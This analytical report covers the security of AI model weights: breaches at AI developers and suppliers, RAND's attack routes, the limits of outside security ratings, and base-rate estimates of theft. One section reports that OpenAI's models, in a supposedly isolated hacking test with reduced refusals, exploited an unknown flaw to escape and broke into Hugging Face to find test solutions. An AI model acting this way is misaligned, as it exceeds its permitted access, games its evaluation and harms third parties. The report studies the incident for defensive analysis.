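No leading AI developer has publicly confirmed the theft of a closed model's weights. AI companies have had many other breaches, and most of the well-known ones began with employees, stolen passwords or suppliers. An outside scan of the victim would have shown few of the weaknesses involved.

### The record on weights

In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found no confirmed and publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025. This finding excludes any theft that a developer suspects but cannot prove, or that a developer or an intelligence agency knows about but keeps secret. No theft from a leading developer appears to have become public in the eleven months after December 2025.

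The closest case since then happened at Fireworks AI, a company that runs open-weight models for other businesses. In early October 2026 it discovered that someone had used its internal credentials to get into customers' accounts. TechRadar's *Uber data breach sees hackers steal license information on thousands of drivers* reports that Fireworks at first had no evidence of access to customers' models. Fireworks later reported that the breach had affected "secrets, datasets, and incomplete models" in a limited set of accounts. Cybernews' *Uber confirms data breach exposing thousands of drivers’ personal information* and Inc. Russia report that Fireworks lists model weights among the compromised data.

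These weights belonged to Fireworks' customers. Given what Fireworks does, many were presumably adapted from open models. Anyone can download the original models, so a thief would gain the customer's adaptation but not a frontier model. It is also unclear from the wording whether the intruders copied the weights or only had access to them. The incident is best recorded as a probable theft of private weights from a hosting company, which is different from, and less serious than, the kind of theft governments worry about.

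The case is still informative about motive. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, reports that investigators blamed the first breach on a well-known criminal group that was after money. Fireworks connects its breaches to a wave of thefts of access to AI models. If the intruders were after such access, they may have reached the models only because the models were in the same accounts as the keys.

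Suspicions of state theft are harder to assess. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who worked at OpenAI and then at Anthropic until September 2026, said on a podcast that he was "90% sure" Chinese spies were already inside both companies. NDTV's *China Already Has Spies At Anthropic And OpenAI* gives no evidence for this. Coxon knows how the companies vet their staff and describes the vetting as minimal, but a researcher would not normally know what a company's counter-intelligence work had found. He also warned that spies could steal models at any time, which is not a claim that they have.

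### Leaks by people who were allowed to have the weights

In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to researchers who applied for them. Within about a week, someone had posted a copy that anyone could download. In January 2024 a model from the French developer Mistral also appeared online. Mistral's chief executive said an employee of a customer with early access had leaked it.

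Nobody had to break into Meta or Mistral, so counting these leaks as failures of the developers' defences would exaggerate how often attackers succeed. But the leaks can't be left out altogether, because the weights reached people who were not supposed to have them. Mistral's case is closer to weight theft, since Meta was already giving LLaMA to many researchers.

It makes more sense to count thefts from developers' own systems separately from leaks by outsiders who were given a copy. The number of thefts depends on how many developers there are and how well they protect themselves, while the number of leaks depends on how many outsiders hold a copy. Suppose a developer gives its weights to 200 researchers, each of whom has a 0.5% chance of leaking them. The chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 63%, even if the developer's own security is perfect. A developer that gives copies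 to nobody avoids this risk, so the LLaMA leak is a poor guide to how safe Anthropic's or OpenAI's weights are.

Both leaks became public because someone posted the files. A state agency that stole a model for its own use would have no reason to post it, so leaks are much more likely than espionage to appear in the public record.

### The main incidents

The table lists twelve well-known incidents at AI developers and the companies that serve them. It leaves out exposures that researchers found by scanning, such as DeepSeek's open database. The delay runs from the start of the incident if that date is public, and otherwise from its discovery.

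| Incident | Cause | What was reached | Time until disclosure | Could a scan of the victim have shown the weakness? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2022–23 | Employee with legitimate access | Confidential files on AI chips and computing systems | About 22 months | No |
| OpenAI, 2023 | Not public | Staff discussions of its technology | More than a year | Unknown |
| Microsoft, 2023–24 | Weak password on an old test account | Emails of senior staff | About eight weeks | Not without trying to log in |
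| Hugging Face, 2024 | Not public | Secrets stored with users' applications | Days | Unknown |
| xAI, 2025 (alleged) | Employee with legitimate access | Trade secrets about its Grok models | About a month | No |
| Anthropic, March 2026 | Unpublished files left open to the public | Internal documents | Unknown | Yes |
| Anthropic, March 2026 | Mistake in publishing software | Source code of its programming tool, Claude Code | Within a day | Yes, once published |
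| Anthropic, April 2026 | Access through a supplier | Use of its restricted model, Claude Mythos | About two weeks | No |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Stolen credentials and unknown software flaws | Internal datasets and credentials | Three to five days | No |
| Fireworks, early October 2026 | Misused internal credentials | Secrets, datasets and incomplete models | Days, but 34 days for the models | No |
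| Fireworks, 24 October 2026 | Breach at a cloud supplier | Billing records and datasets | 16 days | No |
| Cursor, October 2026 | Key held by Fireworks | Session records, internal tools and one software extension | One day for users, 15 for the full account | No |

Only two of the twelve cases began with something visible from outside. Both were Anthropic's mistakes, and neither exposed weights. Employees account for two cases, suppliers for three, and weak or misused credentials for two. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 combined stolen credentials with unknown flaws, and the causes of the remaining two cases are not public.

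The cases on this list were chosen because they became famous, so the numbers can't be treated as percentages of all breaches. A company that finds an exposed server before anyone misuses it has little reason to announce it. Visible faults can also do real damage, as METR's open server did, but METR is much smaller than the leading developers, which may be better at finding such faults.

None of the twelve cases involves the confirmed loss of a frontier model's weights, but at least two exposed information that would help a rival build its own model. The Google files described the systems the company uses to train models. The intruder at OpenAI reached conversations about how its technology works, but not the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. Neither incident shows how hard it would have been to take the weights, because a company can let far fewer employees copy a model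 than read a discussion forum.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The July 2026 attack was unusual because AI models carried it out. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills in an environment that was supposed to be isolated, and it had reduced their tendency to refuse such tasks. According to ITPro's *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’*, the models found a previously unknown flaw, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face to look for solutions to the test.

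Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports unauthorized access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no evidence of tampering with the public models on its platform. Its staff detected and stopped the intrusion, and OpenAI says its own security team also noticed the unusual activity.

One weakness the models used in the attack was visible from outside. Fortune (2026) reported on 29 July that a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, had left a service open that allowed anyone on the internet to run code. The models also used exposed login details to get into four accounts elsewhere. A rating company might have found the open service but would have had no reason to count it against Hugging Face or OpenAI. To foresee this attack, an outsider would have needed to know about weaknesses at companies with no obvious connection to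 the victim.

The way the attack began is more worrying for weight theft. OpenAI had limited the test environment to a single narrow connection for installing software, and the models got out through it. A developer might protect its weights with similar restrictions. Nobody outside OpenAI could have seen the flaw, and OpenAI evidently hadn't either. The weights may still have been out of reach, since OpenAI may guard them much more strictly than a test environment.

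### Breaches through suppliers

The breaches at Fireworks affected its customers. Cursor, which makes an AI programming tool, had given Fireworks a key to a store of shared data. Network Security Magazine's *Cursor Says Stolen Fireworks AI Key Led to Trojanized Claude Code Extension* reports that the attacker used the key to copy records of programming sessions, some of which contained passwords that nobody had removed. Those passwords gave access to several of Cursor's internal tools. On 29 October the attacker used another stolen credential to place a tampered copy of Anthropic's Claude Code extension in Cursor's marketplace, where it stayed for about 11 hours and reached at most 5,000 users.

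Cursor says the attacker did not reach its production systems or its customers' code repositories. The tampered extension does not mean anyone breached Anthropic, although a careless count of incidents mentioning "Claude" could easily include it.

A customer may notice little when an attacker breaches its supplier. Uber had built a cloud environment for Fireworks, and the attacker entered it with Fireworks' valid credentials. David (2026) reports in *Fireworks AI Breach* that Uber's alerts never went off. The intruder presumably looked like a supplier doing its job, so a scan of Uber would have found nothing wrong either.

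Fireworks was one of many platforms affected. Infobae's *Una ola de ciberataques afecta a plataformas de inteligencia artificial* (2026) reports that Wiz counted at least 14 platforms for building and hosting AI applications that reported incidents between the beginning of October and early November. Wiz found no flaw common to all of them and not enough evidence to blame a single group. In several cases the attackers were looking for AI model access keys, which they could use or resell.

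Fourteen incidents in about five weeks is a lot, but we can't calculate a rate per platform without knowing how many such platforms exist. The incidents mostly involve companies that serve application developers. These companies hold other people's keys, which attracts thieves who want free access to models. A leading AI developer holds more valuable assets and probably spends more on protecting them. The count does suggest that criminals find attacking AI companies profitable, so attempts are likely to remain frequent.

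### How long disclosure takes

The delays in the table range from less than a day to almost two years. A Google engineer began copying files in May 2022, and US prosecutors announced charges in March 2024. OpenAI told its staff about an intrusion in April 2023, but the public learned of it only from press reports in July 2024. OpenAI had decided not to announce it because the intruder had not taken information about customers or partners.

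Disclosure was much faster when customers had to do something. In 2024, Hugging Face needed its users to replace their keys, and Cursor needed people to check their computers for signs of the tampered extension. Theft of a developer's weights would be more like the two slow cases, because no customer would need to change a password and the developer would have strong reasons to say nothing while it investigated.

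If a theft of weights typically took as long to become public as the Google case did, one that happened after January 2025 would probably still be unknown in November 2026. The absence of reports is therefore stronger evidence that no thefts happened in 2023 than that none happened in 2026, although there were fewer valuable models to steal in 2023.

The first announcement can also be wrong. Fireworks discovered its first breach on 6 October. On 7 November Infobae was still reporting, in line with the bulletin at the time, that Fireworks had found no evidence of access to models. Two days later, Fireworks announced that the breach had affected incomplete models. Anyone who had added the case to a database on 7 November would have recorded a breach with no weights involved, and might never have corrected it.

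Customers also learned at different times. Uber heard on 9 October and immediately cut its connections with Fireworks. Greig reports that Notion, the workplace software company, was notified on 2 November and heard four days later that attackers might have accessed its customers' data. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) cites a person familiar with the matter as saying that the second breach included tens of thousands of files.

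Early disclosures can omit even the date of an attack. On 16 July, Hugging Face disclosed an attack, and OpenAI (2026) published its own statement on 21 July, but Fortune (2026) noted on 24 July that neither company had said exactly when the attack happened. OpenAI's technical report in August dated it to 11–13 July. Both companies were fairly open by the standards of this field, so an analyst should expect less complete disclosure from others.

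The law affects which details of a breach become public. Uber had to tell state authorities about stolen driving licences, so Cybernews could report that 2,567 people were affected in Massachusetts, 3,430 in South Carolina and 1,873 in Rhode Island. Inc. Russia reports that Uber is notifying almost 150,000 drivers in total. The number, size and value of the models affected at Fireworks are not public.

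### Why a long list can belong to a careful company

Anthropic appears three times in the table, more than any other leading developer. This doesn't show that it is the least secure, because journalists and researchers watch it closely, and a leak of even a few internal documents makes news around the world. The same mistake at an obscure developer might never be reported.

The number of reported breaches depends on how many occur, the share the company detects and the share of those that become public:

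reported breaches = actual breaches × share detected × share disclosed

Suppose developer A suffers four breaches over several years, detects three of them and discloses all three. Developer B suffers eight, detects only two and discloses one. An outsider who compared their public records would wrongly conclude that A had been breached more often.

Detection also depends on what the thief takes. Someone will eventually notice a stolen key if the thief runs up a large bill, but copying a file of weights produces no bill. Wiz traced one stolen key that someone tested about half an hour after the theft. Requests stayed between 14 and 120 a day for the next few days, then reached about 800,000 in 30 hours. Google's investigators, whom Greig quotes, found that fraudulent charges at some organisations had reached $1 million before anyone cut off the access.

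An outsider can look for some signs that a company detects breaches well. Hugging Face noticed its 2026 attack itself, published an account within days and named the kinds of data involved. A company that learns of a breach only from a supplier, a customer or a journalist has probably been monitoring its systems less well. But this evidence also depends on what the company chooses to disclose, and a single incident can be bad luck.

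A short list of known breaches should therefore count for less when the company has never described how it found a breach. DeepSeek's absence from the table, for example, is very weak evidence that nobody has broken into it. The same is true of the other Chinese developers, because Chinese organisations rarely appear in incident databases.

### Does one breach predict another?

Hugging Face suffered a breach in 2024 and another in 2026. Fireworks had two in October 2026, less than three weeks apart, and METR had two security incidents within three months. These cases show that repeat breaches happen, but not that one breach makes another more likely, because they leave out the companies that were breached only once.

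There are good reasons to expect some connection between past and later breaches. A company's habits change slowly, so the weakness behind the first breach may still be there. Attackers may keep passwords from the first break-in, and whatever attracted them usually remains attractive. But a breach can also prompt a company to improve its security. After its 2024 breach, Hugging Face removed one type of shared token and introduced a better system for managing keys, according to SC Media's *AI firm Hugging Face discloses leak of secrets on its Spaces platform*. It isn't clear whether these changes made the 2026 attack harder, since the attackers were new and used previously unknown flaws.

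Bitsight's temporary adjustment for past breaches assumes that a recent breach is informative about the near future. There are too few AI developers to test this assumption on them alone. To illustrate how much a breach could change the estimate, suppose that half of all developers are careless, with a 30% chance of a breach each year, and half are careful, with a 10% chance. A developer chosen at random has a 20% chance of a breach in a given year. If it has one, the probability that it is careless rises from 50% to 75%, and its chance of a breach the next year rises to 25% (0.75 × 30% + 0.25 × 10%). After a year without a breach, its chance for the next year falls to about 19%.

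This is a modest difference, and it assumes that every breach becomes public. If careful developers detect and disclose 90% of their breaches and careless ones only 30%, both groups will report a breach in 9% of years (10% × 90% and 30% × 30%), and a reported breach won't help an outsider tell them apart. If the careless developers were even worse at detection, a reported breach would be a sign of good security. The real detection rates are unknown, so we can't say which of these situations applies to the leading AI developers.

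A breach at a supplier may be a more useful warning. Fireworks announced its first breach in early October, and its website lists Cursor, Notion and the legal technology company Harvey as customers. An outsider who connected these facts could have raised the estimated risk for Cursor before 29 October, when the attacker planted the tampered extension. Le Monde Informatique's *Cursor : une clé volée chez Fireworks AI à l’origine d’une cyberattaque* (2026) reports that Cursor published its explanation on 13 November, more than a month after Fireworks's announcement.

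The warning would also have applied to many companies that apparently weren't harmed. Fireworks has more than 10,000 customers, and only a few have publicly described losses, though others may have kept theirs private. Its announcement would have justified asking Cursor what keys Fireworks held and whether Cursor had replaced them. The answers would have been much more informative than the announcement, but only Cursor and Fireworks had them.

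## Which routes to the weights can be seen from outside?

An outsider can see some of the weaknesses that an amateur thief would use, but almost nothing of the routes that only a state could use. RAND's 2024 study lists 38 routes to model weights in nine categories and estimates which attackers could use each. RAND did not consider which routes are visible from outside, but its list is detailed enough for us to work that out.

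### Which attackers can use which routes

RAND scored each route from 1 to 5 for each attacker class. The scores divide a single operation's chance of success into bands of 20 percentage points, from at most 20% for a 1 to above 80% for a 5. RAND treats a route as feasible for a class if it scores above 1. The table counts the feasible routes in each category.

| Category | Routes | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
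|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Compromising existing credentials | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Undermining the access control system | 4 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Bypassing the main security system | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| AI-specific attacks | 5 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Nontrivial access to data or networks | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Unauthorised physical access | 7 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 7 |
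| Supply chain attacks | 3 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Human intelligence | 5 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Total | 38 | 10 | 15 | 29 | 37 | 38 |

Of the 38 routes, 10 are feasible for amateurs (OC1) and all are feasible for the most capable states (OC5). States are also more likely to succeed on each route. Twenty routes have the top score for likelihood of success for OC5 attackers, compared with two for OC3 and none for OC1 or OC2. Nine routes are feasible only for OC4 or OC5 attackers, though RAND's text gives eight. Six of the nine involve physical access or human intelligence (working through people instead of machines).

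These scores are not probabilities of weight theft. RAND assumed the victim was an average technology company with SL1 protection, so a leading AI developer should be harder to attack. RAND also counted an attack as successful if it brought the thief closer to the weights, even if more steps remained. But each score describes a single operation, and RAND estimates that the top cyber nations can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year.

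The scores summarise the opinions of 32 experts, 14 of whom were senior staff at leading AI companies. Most commented on fewer than half of the routes. The experts largely agreed about ordinary hacking, but their answers varied widely on physical access, supply chains and human intelligence. They disagreed more about state attackers than about weaker ones.

### What an outsider can see

The classification below is this report's own judgement, not a finding by RAND or any other source, and a reasonable reader could rank some categories higher or lower. "Directly" means an outsider can find an actual weakness that a thief could use. A "weak proxy" is a public fact only loosely connected to the weakness.

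| Category | What an outsider sees | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | Directly, in part | Scans find outdated software on public machines, but not unknown flaws or the machines behind the public ones |
| Compromising existing credentials | Directly, in part | Searches find keys in public code, but not how well staff protect the rest |
| Undermining the access control system | Weak proxy | Scans find obsolete encryption on public servers, which may be unrelated to the system that guards the weights |
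| Bypassing the main security system | Directly, in part | An unprotected store of data is visible if it faces the internet, but not if it is on an internal network |
| AI-specific attacks | Weak proxy | Public code and papers show some of the machine-learning software a developer uses, but not how well it is separated from the weights |
| Nontrivial access to data or networks | Nothing | Internal and isolated networks have no public side |
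| Unauthorised physical access | Weak proxy | The location and owner of a data centre are often public, but the guards, locks and searches inside are not |
| Supply chain attacks | Weak proxy | Some suppliers are public and have ratings of their own, but their access to the developer's systems is private |
| Human intelligence | Nothing | Public profiles show who works at a developer, but not who can reach the weights or who might betray it |

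An outsider can partly see three categories of routes, which contain 11 routes in total. These include 8 of the 10 routes feasible for amateurs, 9 of the 15 for OC2 attackers, 11 of the 29 for OC3 attackers, and 11 of the 38 (29%) for the most capable states. The visible shares are actually lower, because some of the 11 routes leave nothing for a scan to find.

The hidden categories matter because a thief needs only one route. RAND warns that extra protection in one category does not make up for a gap in another. Suppose a thief has an independent 2% chance of success through each of the nine categories. The chance that at least one route succeeds is then 1 − 0.98⁹, or 16.6%. If an outsider could confirm that all three partly visible categories were completely closed, that estimate would fall only to 11.4% (1 − 0.98⁶).

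Human intelligence is the most important blind spot. All five of its routes have the top score for OC5 attackers. RAND describes insiders as one of the biggest risks to a system at SL2, which does not try to stop them. If Thiergart was right in 2025 that most leading developers were near the boundary between SL2 and SL3, many may have had new or incomplete defences against insiders.

### Which defences leave a public trace?

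RAND (2024) named eight urgent priorities for leading AI developers. It thought most were feasible within about a year, and that developers had not yet fully implemented them. The table adds a ninth defence, limits on outgoing data, which RAND recommends for the longer term. The judgements about visibility are again this report's own.

| Defence | Public trace | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A security plan focused on theft of the weights | Weak proxy | A safety framework may name the attackers that the developer wants to stop, but the plan itself is private |
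| Centralising copies on a few monitored systems | Weak proxy | Agreements with cloud companies suggest a minimum number of places that hold a copy |
| Reducing the number of people with access | None | Job titles do not show who has permission to use the weights |
| Hardening the interfaces to the model | None | Anyone can use the public product, but not inspect how it connects to the weights |
| Insider threat programmes | Weak proxy | A job advert may mention one |
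| Several layers of defence | None | An outsider sees the outermost layer at best |
| Testing by hired attackers | Weak proxy | A developer may announce a test without publishing the results |
| Confidential computing, which protects data even while a processor is using it | Weak proxy | A developer may announce it without specifying which models it covers |
| Limiting outgoing data | None | The limits apply to connections inside the developer's systems |

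Outsiders can't confirm that any of the nine measures is working. For centralisation, the best clue is where a developer's models run. Anthropic's three cloud providers, for example, presumably all hold copies of its weights. But outsiders can't tell how many other copies exist, or whether researchers keep some on less secure systems.

The number of people with access to the weights is completely hidden from outsiders, and experts disagree about what it should be. Some told RAND that weights cannot be secure unless the number falls sharply, perhaps to the low tens. Others thought such a reduction was unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. If developers published their numbers, outsiders could compare them, but they would also need to know what each person could do with the weights.

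Limits on outgoing data work because frontier models are so large. Copying a 2-terabyte model would take about 33 minutes at one gigabyte per second but 23 days at one megabyte per second, which gives the developer much longer to notice. RAND's SL4 benchmark requires hardware to enforce such limits. Some of the experts considered them extremely useful, while others thought they would be ineffective and would severely restrict legitimate use. An outsider cannot tell whether a developer has a strict limit or none at all.

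Developers can advertise hired security testing more easily than the other measures, but outsiders learn little from an announcement. A developer could truthfully announce an "external security test" that examined only its website. RAND's SL3 benchmark calls for an elite external team with substantial funding and access to the system's design and code. It also calls for tests of insider threats. To judge a test, an outsider would need to know what the testers tried, how far they got and whether the developer fixed the problems they found.

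Two other measures in RAND's benchmarks are more likely to become public. SL2 includes bug bounties, and SL4 includes compliance with FedRAMP High, a US government standard for cloud services. A company that wants government customers has reason to announce that it meets the standard. However, its compliance may cover only the product it sells to the government, not the systems where researchers use the weights.

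### Do scores for ordinary breaches carry over?

Rating companies choose and test their indicators using reported breaches and insurance claims. Much of this data comes from attacks by criminals who try many organisations and exploit those with a weakness, so a visible weakness helps determine who becomes a victim. A state that wants a particular model has already chosen its victim, and a weakness affects only how hard the theft will be.

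The same fault could predict criminal breaches well and be nearly useless for predicting weight theft. Suppose companies with a certain fault have a 20% chance of a criminal breach each year, and companies without it have a 4% chance. The fault multiplies the risk by five. If a state's operation has a 60% chance of success against a developer with the fault and a 55% chance against one without it, the fault multiplies that risk by only 1.09. If a rating company fitted its score to the criminal breaches, the score would greatly overstate how much the fault raises the risk of state theft.

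States can also pay for more ways in. Analysts sometimes judge a system's security by the cost of an attack, such as $500,000 for an unknown flaw in a web browser. RAND warns that this is misleading for states, because they have already built many of their tools and can reuse them. Good everyday security may not stop such tools. Attackers infected the iPhones of employees at Kaspersky, which RAND describes as strongly prioritising security.

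Rating companies can't easily correct their scores for this, because they have few state attacks to learn from. RAND reports that most advanced intruders remain in a system for years before anyone discovers them. It concludes that an analysis based only on detected operations would underestimate how often advanced attacks happen and how feasible they are.

However, if Edwards and colleagues are right about security immaturity, visible faults are a sign of hidden ones. This has some support from RAND's experts, who overwhelmingly agreed that modern, well-implemented foundations are important. Such foundations help a security team monitor its systems and make its other defences work. RAND's security levels are also cumulative, so a system can't meet the SL4 benchmark without the frequent software updates that SL2 requires.

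Skilled attackers also have reasons to use ordinary weaknesses. A state that uses an unknown flaw risks revealing it and losing the chance to use it elsewhere. It avoids that risk by exploiting an unpatched machine or a weak password. Microsoft blamed a Russian state group for its 2023–24 breach, which began with a weak password. RAND gives the example of the serious breach at the password manager LastPass, which began with a flaw that had had a fix for more than two years.

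These cases show that basic faults can lead to serious breaches, but not that outsiders can find those faults. The flaw in the LastPass case was in media software on an employee's personal computer, and nobody could have discovered Microsoft's weak password without trying to log in. Outside scores would help only if companies with such hidden faults also tended to have a larger number of visible ones.

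Bad scores for public machines are therefore better evidence about the risk of weight theft than good scores are. If a developer neglects many of its public machines, a state probably has some easy ways to begin an attack, and the developer is less likely to have the discipline that the higher security levels require. Perfect public machines meet only a small part of the SL1 and SL2 benchmarks, and a good score doesn't show whether the developer has done anything more. Even a bad score can mislead, because a developer may neglect a marketing website that has no connection to its weights.

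### What evidence would decide?

The most direct test would compare companies that investigators believe a state has breached with companies that the same state had similar reasons to attack but is not known to have breached. If the victims had clearly lower ratings before the breach, this would be evidence that the ratings carry over to attacks by states. Choosing the comparison group would be the hardest part, because some of its members may have been breached without knowing it.

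If the true AUC were 60%, such a test would need about 130 victims and 130 comparison companies to have an 80% chance of distinguishing it from the 50% expected from guessing, at the usual 95% confidence level. If the true AUC were 75%, about 21 of each would be enough. There are too few leading AI developers for either test, so the sample would have to include chipmakers, defence companies and others with secrets that states want.

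Investigators' accounts of how state attackers first got in would help too. If most state breaches began with a flaw in a machine reachable from the internet, outside scans would be stronger evidence. If nearly all began with employees, suppliers or unknown flaws, a good security rating would offer little reassurance.

Several developers could also hire the same team to attack their systems and record how close it got to the weights in a fixed time. Comparing outside ratings with these results would avoid the problem of unreported breaches. The results would be less informative about OC5 attackers, because no ordinary testing firm has a state's resources or legal freedom. With only five or six developers, the relationship between ratings and results would have to be very strong to be distinguishable from chance.

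### Job adverts, suppliers and other soft signals

Security ratings leave out some public information about AI developers, such as security job adverts, staff departures, named suppliers, data centre sites and bug bounty terms. This information is about people, suppliers and buildings, which scans mostly miss, but it is hard to interpret.

A job advert for an insider threat investigator suggests that the developer takes the problem seriously, but it could also mean that the developer has no investigator yet or has just lost one. A large number of security adverts could likewise reflect growth or high turnover. An analyst would learn more by following adverts over several years and checking whether the developer filled the jobs.

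Senior hires are easier to interpret. VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* reports that Clinton, who spoke for Anthropic on the subject, had joined the company after 11 years at Google. RAND's SL3 benchmark calls for security experience from leading organisations, so this is relevant evidence, though of the team's experience rather than the measures it has been able to introduce. Several senior security staff leaving within a few months would be a reason for concern, though people in the AI industry also change jobs for better pay.

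Named suppliers give an outsider something specific to check, as the Fireworks breach did for Cursor. A supplier list would be much more useful if it showed which suppliers could reach the weights, because a breach at the company that runs a developer's training cluster matters far more than one at its payroll provider.

A developer's data centre sites indicate how many places it may have to protect, and who owns them. More sites probably mean more copies of the weights and more people with physical access. But a site might only train small models or serve customers who never use the developer's most valuable model, and one badly guarded building could be riskier than five well-guarded ones.

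The terms of a bug bounty state what outsiders may test and how much the developer will pay. If they cover only the public website, the bounty is no evidence about the security of the systems that hold the weights. A large reward for breaking into internal systems would be more encouraging, because a developer that expected many people to succeed could hardly afford to offer it. Cybernews gives companies credit for having any bounty, regardless of its scope or rewards.

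The predictive value of these signals should be treated as unknown, because the prediction studies discussed earlier did not use job adverts or bounty terms. Sarabi and colleagues came closest by using the technologies on a website, which amount to a partial list of suppliers, but they predicted only ordinary incidents.

To test the signals properly, researchers would need to save them for several hundred technology companies now and count incidents over the next few years. Collecting them afterwards would be much less reliable, since companies remove old adverts and a breach can cause resignations and new security hiring. Developers can also easily manipulate the signals once people rely on them, for example by publishing an impressive job advert without hiring anyone.

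### What has changed since 2024

RAND has since applied its approach to research methods, which are harder to protect than weights because they exist in documents, conversations and people's memories. In 2026 Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identified 44 routes to these methods. Their experts rated human intelligence threats as highly feasible for every attacker class. By contrast, in 2024 RAND gave amateurs and OC2 attackers the lowest score for all five human routes to the weights.

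This suggests that the least visible category matters for a wider range of attackers if they would settle for research methods instead of weights. It doesn't directly revise the 2024 scores, because an employee can reveal a method in a casual conversation but can't pass on terabytes of weights that way. The two kinds of theft are still connected, since a stolen model can reveal some of the methods behind it.

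The 2024 scores for weaker attackers may now be too low because of AI. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo expects AI models to increasingly help attackers with fewer resources. RAND marked all five AI-specific routes and two that involve credentials as likely to change very rapidly. Finding unknown software flaws was not among them, but OpenAI's models did this in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face.

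Those were a leading developer's own models, with reduced refusals, so the attack doesn't show that an amateur could do the same. But if amateurs gain access to similar tools, they will be able to use more of the routes that outsiders can't see. A scan currently covers categories containing 8 of the 10 routes feasible for an amateur. That share would fall, and a good rating would become less reassuring even about weak attackers.

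Work on SL5 has also moved from a list of goals towards detailed plans. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes a project with more than 50 participants, including decision-makers at AI developers, data centre operators and chip suppliers. In May 2025 Thiergart said the project aimed to make SL5 an option for US developers within three years. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out a first version of the requirements.

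The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) contains 43 controls and aims for protection against the most capable states by 2028 or 2029. It concentrates on facilities, hardware and staff, because developers have to plan for them years in advance. New buildings, specialised equipment and large numbers of vetted staff are hard to hide completely, so an outsider may be able to tell that a developer has not started work on SL5. Once the building exists, an outsider will find it as hard as it is now to check its isolation from other networks and the rules for the people inside.

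## How could outside evidence be turned into a probability of weight theft?

The standard method is Bayes' rule, which combines a base rate with the strength of a piece of evidence. Researchers have measured both for ordinary breaches, but an analyst estimating the probability of weight theft has to guess at least one, and reasonable guesses can give answers that differ by a factor of ten or more.

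### From a flag to a probability

In Marsh McLennan's insurance data, 2.35% of companies had an incident each year. Suppose a model flags 78% of the companies that will have an incident and 10% of the others, a little less accurate than the results Liu and colleagues reported in 2015. Out of 10,000 companies, 235 will have an incident, and the model will flag 183 of them. It will also flag about 977 of the other 9,765. A flagged company's risk is therefore 183 out of 1,160, or about 16%. An unflagged company's risk is 52 out of 8,840, or about 0.6%.

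The same calculation is shorter in odds, which are a probability divided by one minus itself:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the share of victims that show the evidence, divided by the share of non-victims that show it. Here it is 0.78/0.10 = 7.8 with a flag and 0.22/0.90 = 0.24 without one.

The 16% only illustrates the method, because the base rate comes from insurance data while the model's accuracy is typical of studies of publicly reported incidents. The result also depends heavily on the base rate. If only 0.5% of companies had an incident each year, the same flag would mean a risk of 3.8%.

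### An event that nobody has confirmed

No leading developer has confirmed a theft of closed weights, but a count of zero doesn't mean the risk is zero. Suppose an analyst has followed eight developers for four years, which gives 32 developer-years. If each developer has a probability *p* of losing its weights in a year, the chance of seeing no thefts is (1 − *p*)³². The analyst can look for the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

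(1 − *p*)³² = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/32) = 8.9%

A higher rate would make 32 developer-years without a theft quite surprising. The rule of three, which divides 3 by the number of observations, gives nearly the same answer (3/32 = 9.4%) because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

The 9% is an upper limit. To get a single best estimate, the analyst has to assume how likely theft was before the observations began. Laplace's rule of succession does this by adding one imaginary year with a theft and one without, which gives 1/34, or 2.9%. Adding half a year of each, another common choice, gives 1.5%.

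The limit also holds only if every theft becomes public. If only 30% do, a made-up figure, the 32 developer-years are equivalent to 9.6 developer-years of complete records, and the rule of three gives 3/9.6, or about 31%. If the share were below about 9%, the record would set no limit, because even if all eight developers lost their weights every year, there would be at least a 5% chance that none of the 32 thefts had become public. A share this low is quite possible for thefts by states, given what national security experts told RAND about how few state attacks become public.

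Delays in disclosure weaken the evidence further. If thefts take 22 months to become public, as the Google case did, only about 17 of the 32 developer-years are old enough to count. The limit is then about 17% if every theft eventually becomes public, and over 50% if only 30% do.

The calculation also assumes that thefts at different developers are independent, but a state that broke into a shared cloud provider might steal weights from several of them at once. In the extreme case, where either all eight developers lose their weights in a given year or none does, the analyst has only four observations, one per year, and the limit is 53%.

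### Which developers, and which events?

A reference class is the group of cases an analyst counts to get a base rate. Suppose the eight developers are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI, xAI and two others with no known incident, and we treat them all as if they had existed for the full four years. The rate then depends on what counts as an event.

| What counts as an event | Events in 32 developer-years | Yearly rate per developer |
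|---|---|---|
| Confirmed theft of closed weights from the developer's own systems | 0 | At most about 9% |
| Such a theft, or a leak by someone the developer had given a copy | 2 | 6% |
| Any well-known security incident, including one that is only alleged | 6 | 19% |

The two leaks were of Meta's LLaMA and Mistral's model. RAND wrote in 2024 that one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly in at least one case, "and arguably two", so even the count of two is open to dispute. The six incidents are the ones at Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic described earlier. Their rate is eight times the 2.35% for insured companies, but AI developers aren't necessarily eight times as easy to breach, because journalists watch them far more closely and the six include mistakes that no insurer would have heard about.

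The upper limit also depends on which developers are counted. Meta and Mistral have published the weights of many of their models, so an analyst interested in closed weights might exclude them and any other developers that do the same. If five developers remain, there are 20 developer-years and the upper limit rises to 15%.

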